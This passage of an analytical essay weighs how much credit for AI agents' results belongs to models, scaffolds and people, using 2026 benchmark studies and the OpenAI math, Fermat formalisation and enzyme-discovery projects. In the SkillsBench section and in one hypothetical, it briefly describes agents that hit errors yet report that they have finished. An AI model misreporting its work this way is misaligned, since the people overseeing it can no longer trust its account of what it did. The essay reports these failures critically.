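| Scaffold first | 50 − 20 = 30 | 65 − 50 = 15 |
| Model first | 65 − 60 = 5 | 60 − 20 = 40 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 17.5 | 27.5 |

In Liu and Han's larger set, Qwen3.8-27B solved 70.1% of tasks in OpenCode and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent, while Opus 5.5 solved 93.4% and 93.1%. Ignoring the slightly different task sets, moving from Qwen in OpenCode to Opus in mini-SWE-agent adds 23 points. Applying the same method and averaging over the two orders of change attributes about 4.5 points to the scaffold and about 18.5 to the model. Nearly all the scaffold's share comes from changing the scaffold first, which adds 9.2 points for Qwen, because Opus gains nothing from the same change.

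Averaging is fair to both improvements, but it hides how strongly each depends on the other. *When Agents Fail* (2026) added one effect for the model and another for the scaffold to predict how often agents would complete valid runs. For one model, Kimi K2.7, the predictions were off by about 20 points in all four scaffolds, too high in two and too low in two.

It is harder to divide credit for the whole 65 between the model and the scaffold. A model with no scaffold can't open a file, so it scores 0. A scaffold with no model also scores 0, as does having neither. Only the two together score 65, so the Shapley value gives each of them 32.5.

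Scoring the model and scaffold together, each alone, and with neither present would give the same four scores for two very different agents. In one, the scaffold is a plain loop with a command line, and the model finds and repairs every bug. In the other, somebody has written all the repairs into the scaffold, and the model only copies them into the right files. The scores match because neither part works alone in either agent, yet the model deserves most of the credit in the first case and hardly any in the second.

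The shares also depend on how we count the parts. If we count the loop and the command line separately, there are three parts that can't work without the others, and each gets about 21.7. The model's share then drops from a half to a third, although the agent hasn't changed.

How easily a part can be replaced is a better guide to the credit it deserves than the Shapley value, but it can also mislead. Liu and Han's results show that a programmer could replace Claude Code with 100 lines of Python and usually lose very little performance, whereas replacing Opus 5.5 with a weaker model would lower performance a lot. This suggests that the scaffold deserves little credit. But if ten locksmiths knew the combination to Nora's safe, any one of them would be easy to replace, and the one who read it out would still have supplied the answer. We have to read an agent's prompts and log to see what the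 model and the scaffold each did.

### Human design in the weights

Companies now train models to work as agents, often inside the kind of scaffold they will run in. A sceptic could therefore say that the studies above measured the wrong thing. Perhaps a scaffold's instructions make little difference because the model already learned to follow them in training, and the human design is now in the weights instead of the prompt.

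*DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. It compares open models with versions that developers had trained further on recorded work in one scaffold. The table shows one example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model that the company Nebius trained on recordings from a scaffold called OpenHands.

| | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
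| Before training | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| After training | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |
| Gain in points | 24.5 | 19.2 | 8.2 | 6.4 |

After training, the model scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, compared with 11 points lower before training. So it had evidently learned some habits that were useful mainly in the scaffold it was trained in. But it improved in every other scaffold too, and in Claude Code it kept almost four-fifths of its gain.

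SWE-Lego, a second model trained in OpenHands, improved even more in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. But it scored only 8.4% in OpenCode, because it wrote its commands in a format that OpenCode couldn't read. This failure is much like GLM 5.1's trouble with patches and is weak evidence about SWE-Lego's ability to repair code.

Thangarajah and colleagues think that much of the loss comes from different conventions for planning, such as when to stop exploring and start making changes. When they asked two of the trained models to write a plan before starting, scores rose by about 2 points in Claude Code and OpenCode. Plans by stronger models helped much more, so these models still had a considerable prompter gap. They then trained a model on a small set of successful runs that began with a plan. All the runs came from Claude Code, but the model also improved in scaffolds it had never been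 trained in.

Both results matter for the sceptic's argument, because a model that has absorbed one scaffold's design too narrowly should do worse in other scaffolds. The Nebius model did, and GPT-6 Luna and Terra may have done so in Ramp's test. Opus 5.5 did about as well in other scaffolds as in Anthropic's own. It solved 36 or 37 of the 45 hardest tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode. It can evidently use whatever it learned from Anthropic's scaffold in other scaffolds too. This isn't conclusive, because mini-SWE-agent is public and widely used, and Anthropic may have trained its models in something very similar. A scaffold with new tools and conventions would be a stricter test, for the same reason that an unfamiliar game is.

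Even if Opus passed that test, the sceptic would be right about part of the credit. A small difference between scaffolds shows only how much they add now, not how much their designers contributed during training. If those designers taught the model to run the tests before finishing, they deserve credit for that, as Leo's tutor does for "big ones at the bottom". But the habit can still be the model's own. There would be better evidence for this if, in a project that has no tests, the model still checked its work by writing one or running the program, rather than typing the usual test command, getting an error and reporting that it had finished.

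## Scaffolds written by one model and used by another

Developers increasingly let models write parts of the scaffold. If another model supplied the advice or plan, the acting model still had outside help, so the agent's success may not be the acting model's own even when no person wrote the advice. In the ledger example, if a second model had put the line about differences divisible by nine into the system prompt, the acting model would have received exactly the same help as it did from the former bookkeeper.

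In Continual Harness, one model both played Pokémon and refined the scaffold, so the results couldn't show which job a weak model did badly. Other experiments give the two jobs to different models.

### A program that rejects illegal moves

In a chess competition for language models, illegal moves caused 78% of the losses by Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models. People often write code to prevent such moves. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Flash write the code for 145 text games, from chess and sudoku to unusual variants. They removed any list of legal moves from the games' text.

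For each game, Flash wrote two Python functions, one that proposes a move and one that checks whether a move is legal. It improved them in a loop:

1. The code plays ten copies of the game, for up to 1,000 steps. A copy stops when the code crashes or makes an illegal move.
2. A critic collects up to five of the failed steps and their error messages.
3. Flash rewrites the code. If the checker approved an illegal move, both functions need work. If it correctly rejected the move, only the proposing function does.
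4. A search program keeps all the versions in a tree and picks one to revise next. It favours versions with a high share of legal moves but sometimes tries a less promising one.

The loop ends when every move is legal or time runs out. It took 14.5 rounds on average, though chess needed 64. With the finished code, every move was legal in all 145 new test games.

When Flash itself played, it chose each move, and if the checker rejected the move, the scaffold prompted Flash again with a warning. Across 16 two-player games, Flash with the checker won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%. In 16 one-player games, it earned an average reward of 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Pro and 0.673 for Flash without the checker.

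The checker contained no strategy, so Flash deserves credit for choosing good moves. But its record of legal moves is poor evidence that it followed the rules when playing, for the same reason that Temp's true beliefs were poor evidence about his thermometer. (In Peg Jump, Flash's share of legal moves rose from 68% only to 98%, presumably because it tried some moves that had never come up in testing.) Flash did work out the rules when writing the checker, with the games' error messages to correct it, but it could still break a rule in play after putting that rule into code.

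### Who can play when the program runs alone?

Lou and colleagues then had Flash write programs that played the 16 one-player games without any model. The search now also took account of the game's reward r, between 0 and 1:

score of a version = 0 if it makes an illegal move, otherwise 0.5 + 0.5r.

The programs earned 0.870 after an average of 89.4 rounds, slightly more than the 0.844 that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 earned with high reasoning. GPT-5.2 did better than the programs in five games and worse in three, but it played each game only five times. The table shows the average reward in four games.

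| Game | Flash alone | Flash with its checker | Flash's program alone | GPT-5.2, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg Jump | 0.325 | 0.782 | 1.000 | 0.429 |
| 2048 | 0.215 | 0.308 | 0.912 | 0.745 |
| Minesweeper | 0.637 | 0.686 | 0.940 | 1.000 |
| Bandit | 0.398 | 0.208 | 0.459 | 1.000 |

The Minesweeper program starts near the centre and uses the numbers on the board to work out which squares must be safe. If it finds none, it picks the square with the lowest estimated risk. Its moves change with the board in the right way, so it passes the test failed by the model that always answered 57. In a good sense, then, the program can play Minesweeper, but it can't play anything else. It also calculates risk as if the board had ten mines, even if the actual number is different.

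Flash plays worse than the program it wrote, at least when someone shows it a board and asks for a move. Similarly, an amateur who writes a chess engine that beats grandmasters doesn't become a grandmaster, but she could write an engine for another game, which her engine can't do. Flash wrote a program for each of the 16 games. So each program can play one game, while the model can write programs that play games of this kind. We could also credit the whole system with an ability, but that wouldn't tell us which part worked out how to win.

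Flash also needed people's help to write programs this good. Lou and colleagues told it to write the functions, specified their form, designed the search and gave general advice, such as to look for ways to avoid running in loops. They gave it no strategy for Peg Jump, but they did make the decision to solve the game by writing and testing a program, which is an excellent plan. If a model were asked only to win at Peg Jump and made that decision itself, it would be fair to say that it could win, just as a person can work out her taxes even if she has to build a spreadsheet first.

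### Seven models as writers and users

Writing a good scaffold, using one and doing the task unaided are three different abilities, and each needs its own experiment. To measure writing, researchers have to change the model that writes the scaffold and keep the model that uses it the same. To measure use, they have to do the reverse. To measure unaided ability, they have to give the model only a plain task and the few tools that any agent needs.

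Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) did all of this with seven models in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*. The tasks were the 500 bug repairs of SWE-bench Verified, 500 requests from MCP-Atlas that each take several calls to outside tools, and 86 varied jobs from SkillsBench. An agent worked through the tasks in batches. After each batch, a second model read the logs and wrote or revised "skills", written procedures that the agent can load later. On MCP-Atlas, it could also change the system prompt and add memories. Each attempt was scored before the second model saw its log, so nothing it wrote could give away that task's solution.

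The updates written by Claude Opus 4.6 raised the success of three acting models by an average of 7.4 percentage points on bug repairs, 3.6 on MCP-Atlas and 2.3 on SkillsBench. Those written by Qwen3.5-9B, a far smaller model, raised it by an average of 6.8, 1.0 and 3.8 points. The best and worst of the seven models that wrote updates were no more than 3.1 points apart on any benchmark.

Lin and colleagues probably go too far in concluding that the ability to write updates hardly depends on how good a model is at the tasks. On MCP-Atlas, Opus's updates helped over three times as much as Qwen's, and Qwen's lead on SkillsBench comes to only four successes out of 258. On bug repairs, most of the average gain came from one acting model, Qwen3-235B, which rose from 20.7% to between 35% and 40% whichever model wrote the updates. Still, the writers differed much less than their own task scores would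 suggest.

One reason may be that a good note is often short and fairly obvious once somebody has seen the failure. In a data-processing task, Opus left out a filter for one type of event and scored 0.67. With a skill written by either Qwen3.5-9B or Opus, it scored 1.0, and the two skills listed the same five steps. The small model, Qwen, was also reading Opus's logs when Opus was the acting model, so some of the ideas in its notes may have been Opus's.

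The acting model made more difference. The table lists the acting models, strongest first, with each one's success rate using the original scaffold and then using updates by the best of three writers.

| Acting model | Bug repairs | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% to 76.8% | 61.0% to 64.6% | 25.6% to 31.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% to 76.0% | 54.0% to 57.2% | 24.4% to 27.9% |
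| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% to 68.4% | 42.4% to 46.0% | 5.8% to 20.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% to 42.0% | 28.0% to 35.0% | 0.0% to 7.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% to 40.0% | 25.0% to 29.3% | 4.7% to 5.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% to 8.0% | 3.6% to 4.6% | 0.0% to 5.8% |

Mid-strength models gained the most. This pattern is clear on bug repair, weaker on MCP-Atlas, and less regular on SkillsBench. The strongest models had less room to improve, but that can't explain why Qwen3-32B, the weakest, gained so little on the first two benchmarks.

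Lin and colleagues looked for the explanation in the SkillsBench logs and found two kinds of failure. The first was failing to load a skill. Qwen3-32B loaded one in 25% of its runs, compared with about 96% for the strongest models. In one run, Qwen3-32B picked the right skill but put the request to load it inside a longer command, which the environment rejected. This failure is partly a formatting problem, as with GLM 5.1's patches.

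The second failure was that models loaded a skill but didn't follow it. A model acting as judge found that Qwen3-32B followed its loaded skills in 14% of cases and Opus in 76%. Qwen3-235B loaded skills as often as Opus did but followed them only 35% of the time. One skill for turning an essay into an audiobook listed other methods to try if the first didn't work. Qwen3-32B hit a missing file at the first step, never tried the alternatives, and reported that it had finished.

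### What the writer has to go on

The writers in that study could read logs of earlier attempts. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that wrote their own skills before starting a task. Compared with having no skills, success fell by 8.1 points with Claude Opus 4.7, 11.3 with GPT-5.5 and 11.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skills from human experts raised the same three agents' success by 18.2 to 24.8 points. The agents sometimes failed to find the skills they had written, wrote skills instead of working on the task, or confidently wrote skills that were wrong.

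These were strong models, so a model that can do a task can't necessarily write good instructions for it in advance. But *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that model-written skills often did better than handcrafted ones on a different set of workplace tasks, so the result may not hold for other kinds of work.

Experience helps a writer only if it applies to later tasks. Hu (2026), in *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, studied agents that attempt each task only once. This is common outside benchmarks, where an agent may not be able to undo its actions and try again. The agent's prompt included a growing playbook of lessons, which an optimizer revised after each task. Hu tried two versions in which the optimizer also kept its own memory, to see whether it would get better at revising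 the playbook.

Neither version reliably improved on the ordinary method in AppWorld, a set of related tasks in simulated apps. In a test with a smaller model, the optimizer with a memory produced a much longer playbook and the agent did worse. On Toolathlon, a harder and more varied benchmark, agents with the ordinary playbook did not consistently beat agents that kept no lessons.

Hu then audited 74 tasks that agents often failed. All 74 had problems in the benchmark itself, and in 35 the agent had also made mistakes. Since Hu picked tasks with many failures, these figures don't show how common such problems are. But they weaken the Toolathlon result as evidence that models write bad notes. If a faulty test fails a correct answer, even a model that writes careful notes may record that the plan was wrong.

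### What the acting model could already do

When a scaffold raises a model's score, the model may be succeeding more often at tasks it could already solve sometimes, or it may be solving tasks it could not solve before. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write scaffolds for smaller models. To distinguish the two explanations, they ran each task many times and counted the tasks a model solved at least once.

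On LawBench, the task was to predict the criminal charges in a legal case from examples. Opus's scaffold raised GPT-OSS-20B's single-attempt success by 25 points. But with the original scaffold, the model had already solved 53 of the 100 tasks at least once in 64 attempts each. With the new one, it solved 49 of those 53 and seven others. The 49 tasks accounted for 21 of the 25 points, so the scaffold mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve occasionally. In terms of the prompter gap, the scaffold made the model more likely to use a good approach it already had, and Opus gets the credit for that increase.

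The scaffold did expand what the model could do in some cases. One question, about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, came from a set whose questions require searching for several articles. With the original scaffold, Qwen3-8B's second search only restated the question, and the model never found the right article in 128 attempts. With the new scaffold, it searched for what the first search had turned up, found the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. Qwen could evidently read and use the article, but Opus had supplied the method for finding it.

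This gives a stricter standard for the unaided ability than a single score. A model that never succeeds in 128 plain attempts lacks the ability under those conditions, even if it always succeeds with help. One success in 64 may be luck, so it needs the same checks for coincidence as before. Scaffolds can also make a model less able. When Kim and colleagues used the LawBench scaffold on three new sets of texts, the model solved fewer tasks over 64 attempts than with the original. For one set it chose a prompt that allowed several labels, as legal cases require, although each text needed exactly one.

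### Own notes and borrowed notes

A note is just text in the prompt, so a model will succeed equally often with its own note and with another model's if the words are the same. In practice, the words differ. In *Memory Transfer Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents notes from other kinds of programming task. GPT-5-mini solved 51.5% of its tasks without notes, 51.8% and 52.8% with notes by two other models, and 54.3% with its own. DeepSeek V3.2 also did slightly better with its own notes than with borrowed ones, while Qwen3-Coder scored 41.3% with either.

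In *MemoHarness* (2026), a scaffold found in a search with GPT-5.3-Codex raised the scores of all six other models that used it by 3.8 to 23.3 points. However, *MemCollab* (2026) reports that passing one model's memory to another unchanged can lower performance, because the memory mixes generally useful knowledge with the first model's biases.

Notes can also leave out what their writer does by habit. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), models controlled simulated robots using notes written by GPT-6 Astra. The notes more than doubled the success rate of Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Astra always closed the gripper fully on an object it had lifted, so it never wrote this down, and models without the habit couldn't learn it from the notes. The notes were enough for Astra because it already did what they left out.

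More importantly, a model deserves more credit for success with a scaffold it wrote itself, because it could probably write another if someone deleted the first. A model with fixed weights is much like a man who can't form new memories and works from a notebook. If he loses a notebook he wrote himself, he can fill another by going through the same experiences, but he may be unable to replace one he copied from a colleague. In *Self-Harness* (2026), three models each revised their own scaffolds without a stronger model's help, and all of them improved on new tasks in all three benchmarks. People designed the process, including the tests that a revision had to pass, but each model found its own weaknesses and wrote the changes. Those gains are evidence that a model can both write and use a scaffold, whereas gains from a borrowed scaffold show only that it can use one.

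## Mathematics and biology: one prompt, or a team of agents under human direction

Unlike the tasks in those experiments, research problems often have no known answer for a prompter to give away, even by accident. But people still decide what to work on, what advice to give and which results to believe. They did so to very different degrees in three projects that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in September and October 2026.

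### A single prompt for each problem

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can find approximate answers to hard problems, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems in an internal evaluation, and OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. The manuscripts fall into 372 families, each of which can contain a main result along with its consequences or alternative proofs.

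OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. It didn't publish the prompts. An advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI had set up wanted AI companies to disclose them, Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said people should treat the claim about single prompts as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results. Checking the proofs can't settle his doubt, which is about how the model reached them.

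Without the prompts, the claim is also less informative than it seems, because it is about the number of messages and not the ideas in them. The bookkeeper needed only one prompt to get the model to find the swapped digits. OpenAI gives more useful information in The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, where it says that most of the results followed one fixed procedure. If the instructions were the same for thousands of problems, in fields from number theory to statistical physics, they can't have contained the key idea for each one. They could still have contained general advice, such as to try small cases first or to look for a counterexample as well as a proof, and whoever wrote that advice would deserve a little credit for every paper.

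Two prominent results, one about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and one about a special case of the Hodge Conjecture, did not come from the standard procedure, so they are weaker evidence of what the model does with a single prompt. People edited the zeta paper to make it more readable, though this may not have added any mathematics.

For the rest of the papers, people still picked the 4,000 problems, designed the procedure and paid for the computing, which averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking per result. Mathematicians had posed the problems, often with a guess at the answer. Someone who asks for a proof of a conjecture hints that experts expect it to be true. This hint is less dependable than the one students get from an examination, because the conjecture may be false.

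### What a success rate of 9% means

Dividing the number of families by the number of problems gives

372 ÷ 4,000 = 9.3%.

The 9.3% figure is only roughly the share of problems that the model solved. One family may answer several problems, or make partial progress on one. OpenAI also left out results it considered too minor, so the model may have solved more than it published. The rate also depends on which problems OpenAI chose. Nobody else had solved these problems, so 9.3% shouldn't be read as a low exam mark.

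If the prompts were plain statements of the problems, 9.3% is a rough estimate of the model's self-prompted success on this list. Its best-prompt success is much harder to estimate, because writing a very helpful prompt for an unsolved problem usually requires knowing part of the solution.

The rate also doesn't show how reliably the model would solve the same problem again. Suppose it had a 9.3% chance on every problem, independently on each attempt. Ten attempts would then solve about 62% of the list:

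1 − (1 − 0.093)¹⁰ ≈ 0.62.

If it instead always solves the same 9.3% of the problems and never the others, ten attempts would solve no more problems than one attempt did. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, and OpenAI would have to run the same problems again to find out where.

Readers of the papers need a different figure, the share of published proofs that are right. It could be far higher than 9.3%, because OpenAI chose what to publish. Many of the papers came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. For those papers, the main remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the intended theorem. For the others, a mathematician still has to read the argument, and OpenAI says some of them may contain errors, as The Free Press Journal reports.

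Credit also depends on how the good papers were separated from the bad ones, as it did when an agent had several attempts and somebody else supplied the checker. The model may have written 4,000 confident arguments and left people to find the few hundred that worked, or it may have recognised most of its own failures. The 9.3% figure fits both cases, but the model would deserve much more credit in the second.

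OpenAI had explained the division of work more clearly for a smaller release in August. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal version of the company's Astra model found the arguments, using tokens that would have cost about $2,000 in total. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model wrote a Lean version of each argument. By this account, people mainly helped to explain mathematics that the model had already worked out.

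### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

People directed the second project while it was running. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had published a proof in 1995, so the task was to formalise it, which means writing it in Lean with all the steps that human readers take for granted. Mathematicians had expected this to take years. Dozens of Claude agents did it in 11 days, from 7 to 17 August according to the timeline in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. They wrote 13 million lines, and the finished proof uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

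Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also has a research group at Columbia University, started the project and gave the agents occasional instructions.

| Decision | Who made it |
|---|---|
| To attempt a complete proof in Lean | Peng |
| The overall strategy | Wiles and later mathematicians, whose simplified version of his proof the agents followed |
| Which large parts to hurry along | Peng, in messages such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" |
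| Which theorem to attempt next | The agents, using a graph of which theorems depended on which |
| How to define the concepts and prove the intermediate theorems | The agents |
| Whether to accept the result | Lean checked the proof, and another program confirmed that it proved the right statement |

Peng's messages guided the agents without giving them any steps of a proof. The messages may still have helped a lot, since someone who knows which parts of a proof take longest can stop a team from leaving those parts until the end. Anthropic didn't report a run without the messages, so we can't tell how much they helped.

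Counting Peng's messages would leave out his larger contribution, which came before the successful run. In the first attempts, the agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after the team switched to Prove2Me, a platform Peng had built with three colleagues. DAPLab (2026), his laboratory at Columbia, names them as Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha. Prove2Me stores the graph of theorems, so an agent can see what still needs proving without remembering the whole project. It also keeps a plain-language description of each theorem, which helps agents find and reuse earlier work.

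The failed attempts contributed about 7% of the final proof's lines, not counting boilerplate. So the agents could do some of the mathematics without the platform, but couldn't manage a project of this size. Prove2Me supplied much of the coordination and memory, and the model wrote the Lean proofs. In a smaller experiment, agents on three ordinary Claude subscriptions also used the platform, and in three days they formalised Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

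Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, called Claude's work an extraordinary achievement in formalisation. He also said, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, that we learn nothing about mathematics from it. Both remarks can be true because the agents worked from an existing proof. Claude Fable 5 had similar help in Pokémon from walkthroughs it remembered, but a player can follow a walkthrough directly, while Wiles's proof leaves out a huge number of steps that Lean requires. The result is therefore very good evidence that Claude, with a suitable platform, can formalise difficult mathematics, but much weaker evidence that it could have found the proof's strategy.

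### Two accounts of an enzyme discovery

The third project is harder to judge because people disagree about how much humans directed it. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene beside it and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic didn't know what the system does.

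Anthropic reports in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Constantin (2026) describes the process in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*. The scientists wrote one research brief, in which they asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for new kinds of reverse transcriptase system. Agents based on the model Claude Mythos 5 then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and the agents opened new tasks as they went. They filed 19 reports for people to read.

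The agents found the repeats during a side investigation, when one agent sent another to inspect the DNA next to an unusual group of the enzymes. The second agent read the DNA as plain text, a long string of the letters A, C, G and T, and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it counted the repeats and checked whether any known system or published paper contained something similar. According to SMARTmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, the brief had not mentioned repeats. If so, this was impressive self-prompting, because the agents set themselves a task that led to something nobody had asked for.

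However, SMARTmania also reports that the brief included an instruction to look for unknown partner genes directly beside the enzymes, which is where the repeats are too. The scientists also supplied five examples of reverse transcriptases, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. So people had chosen the type of enzyme and told the agents to look in the right place, but the agents still had to notice the pattern and realise that it mattered.

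Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says he and his colleagues had been studying the same systems for four years and had recognised the repeats more than a year earlier. They hadn't published this, but Mestre had used Claude throughout his research and had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the systems with it. He was also struck that Anthropic's agents had used data from the same 2022 experiment his team had analysed. The New York Times reviewed messages and other records that seem to confirm that Claude was extensively involved in his work.

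Mestre offered two possible explanations in a CNN article carried by Scripps News, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. One is that information about his work somehow got into the model's training. The other, which he finds more plausible, is that the search involved much more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he couldn't prove it. Anthropic replied that it did not train Claude on user transcripts, that its biologists have no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

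Mestre's second explanation has some support. He says the systems are rare and their repeats are hard to tell from random DNA, so he doubts that agents could have found the systems so quickly without guidance. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many people in the field knew about these systems. Goel (2026) explains in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that the enzyme itself was already known from a jumbo phage, an unusually large virus that infects bacteria. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that its lead author, Peter Yoon, had worked in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR.

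People with that experience would probably write a good brief, but their experience isn't evidence that they stepped in during the 21.5 hours or knew about the repeats beforehand. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought Claude had received a broad direction and had to judge for itself what was interesting, which he called a real change from asking a model to analyse a particular dataset. Finkelstein also said research groups often arrive at the same result independently, and Mestre himself allowed for coincidence.

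The two sides disagree less about the facts than the headlines suggest. Anthropic says its scientists gave high-level direction, and Mestre suspects that this direction was more substantial than it sounds. The scientists did not describe their precise prompts. Publishing those prompts and the agents' logs would do more to show how much direction they gave than further statements from either side.

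A better test would be to rerun the search several times, with and without the advice to look beside the enzymes, and count how often an agent reports the repeats. That rate can't be estimated from the 949 sessions, because they all belonged to a single search. It would also help to check whether any of the other 18 reports describe real systems that no user had ever discussed with Claude, since a leak from Mestre's chats couldn't explain those.

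Mestre's earlier result doesn't by itself count against Claude's ability, because solving a problem independently still shows ability even if someone else solved it first. A leak would be different, because Claude might then have been following a description of the answer, like a model whose training data contained the solution to the ledger. On the present evidence, the agents deserve substantial credit for noticing and investigating the repeats, and the people who wrote the brief deserve more credit than "high-level direction" implies.

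### A scale of autonomy

In 2026, Google DeepMind proposed a scale for AI-assisted mathematics with three levels of autonomy: mainly human work, collaboration between people and AI, and essentially autonomous work. It grades the importance of a result separately, which is sensible because a model can prove something trivial on its own or help people prove something important.

If OpenAI's description is right, most of the 722 manuscripts belong at the autonomous level. The zeta and Hodge papers are harder to place because they didn't follow the standard procedure. The Fermat project is closer to a collaboration, since Peng kept setting mathematical priorities and the strategy came from existing work. But "collaboration" also covers a project in which a mathematician and a model each find half of a new proof, whereas the agents in the Fermat project wrote all 29,500 intermediate proofs.

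The scale wasn't made for biology, and the level it gives the enzyme search depends on where the project is taken to begin and end. The 21.5 hours of searching may have been autonomous, but the research as a whole was not, because people wrote the brief, reviewed the reports and ran the laboratory experiments, which showed that cells produce a set of short RNAs from the repeats. Grading each stage separately is more accurate, much as the table for the ledger agent listed who supplied each part of the run.

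### Authorship, responsibility and ability

The companies also differ in whose name they put on a result. OpenAI signs its mathematics papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author. The Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians, reserves credit for humans. It dates from June 2026, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

Anthropic doesn't always follow its practice. Its timeline of the Fermat proof is published under the company's name, and the lead author of the enzyme paper is Yoon, although the company says Claude made the discovery. The bylines may differ only because the two fields have different customs, so they don't show that Claude did less, or can do less, in biology than in mathematics.

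A byline identifies who is responsible for a paper as well as who had the ideas. Responsibility means answering questions about the paper and correcting or withdrawing it if it turns out to be wrong. OpenAI has promised to fix mistakes in its manuscripts quickly and to record each correction as a new version. A model may be able to find and repair an error when asked, but it can't promise to be available in five years, because the company decides whether to keep running it. This is a good reason to require a person or a company to answer for every paper, whether or not the model could prove the theorem.

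People often separate responsibility for a work from the ability to produce it. A politician takes responsibility for a speech that a speechwriter wrote, and nobody concludes that the speechwriter can't write. A mathematician could accept the Leiden Declaration's rule and still think that OpenAI's model found a proof by itself. Naming Claude as the author also doesn't show that it worked alone. A byline with only Claude's name on the Fermat proof would leave out Peng and the other people who built Prove2Me.

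Mestre's complaint is partly about priority, which is a separate issue. If his dates are right, he and his colleagues recognised the repeats before Claude's agents did, and they deserve credit for that even if the agents later found the repeats without help.
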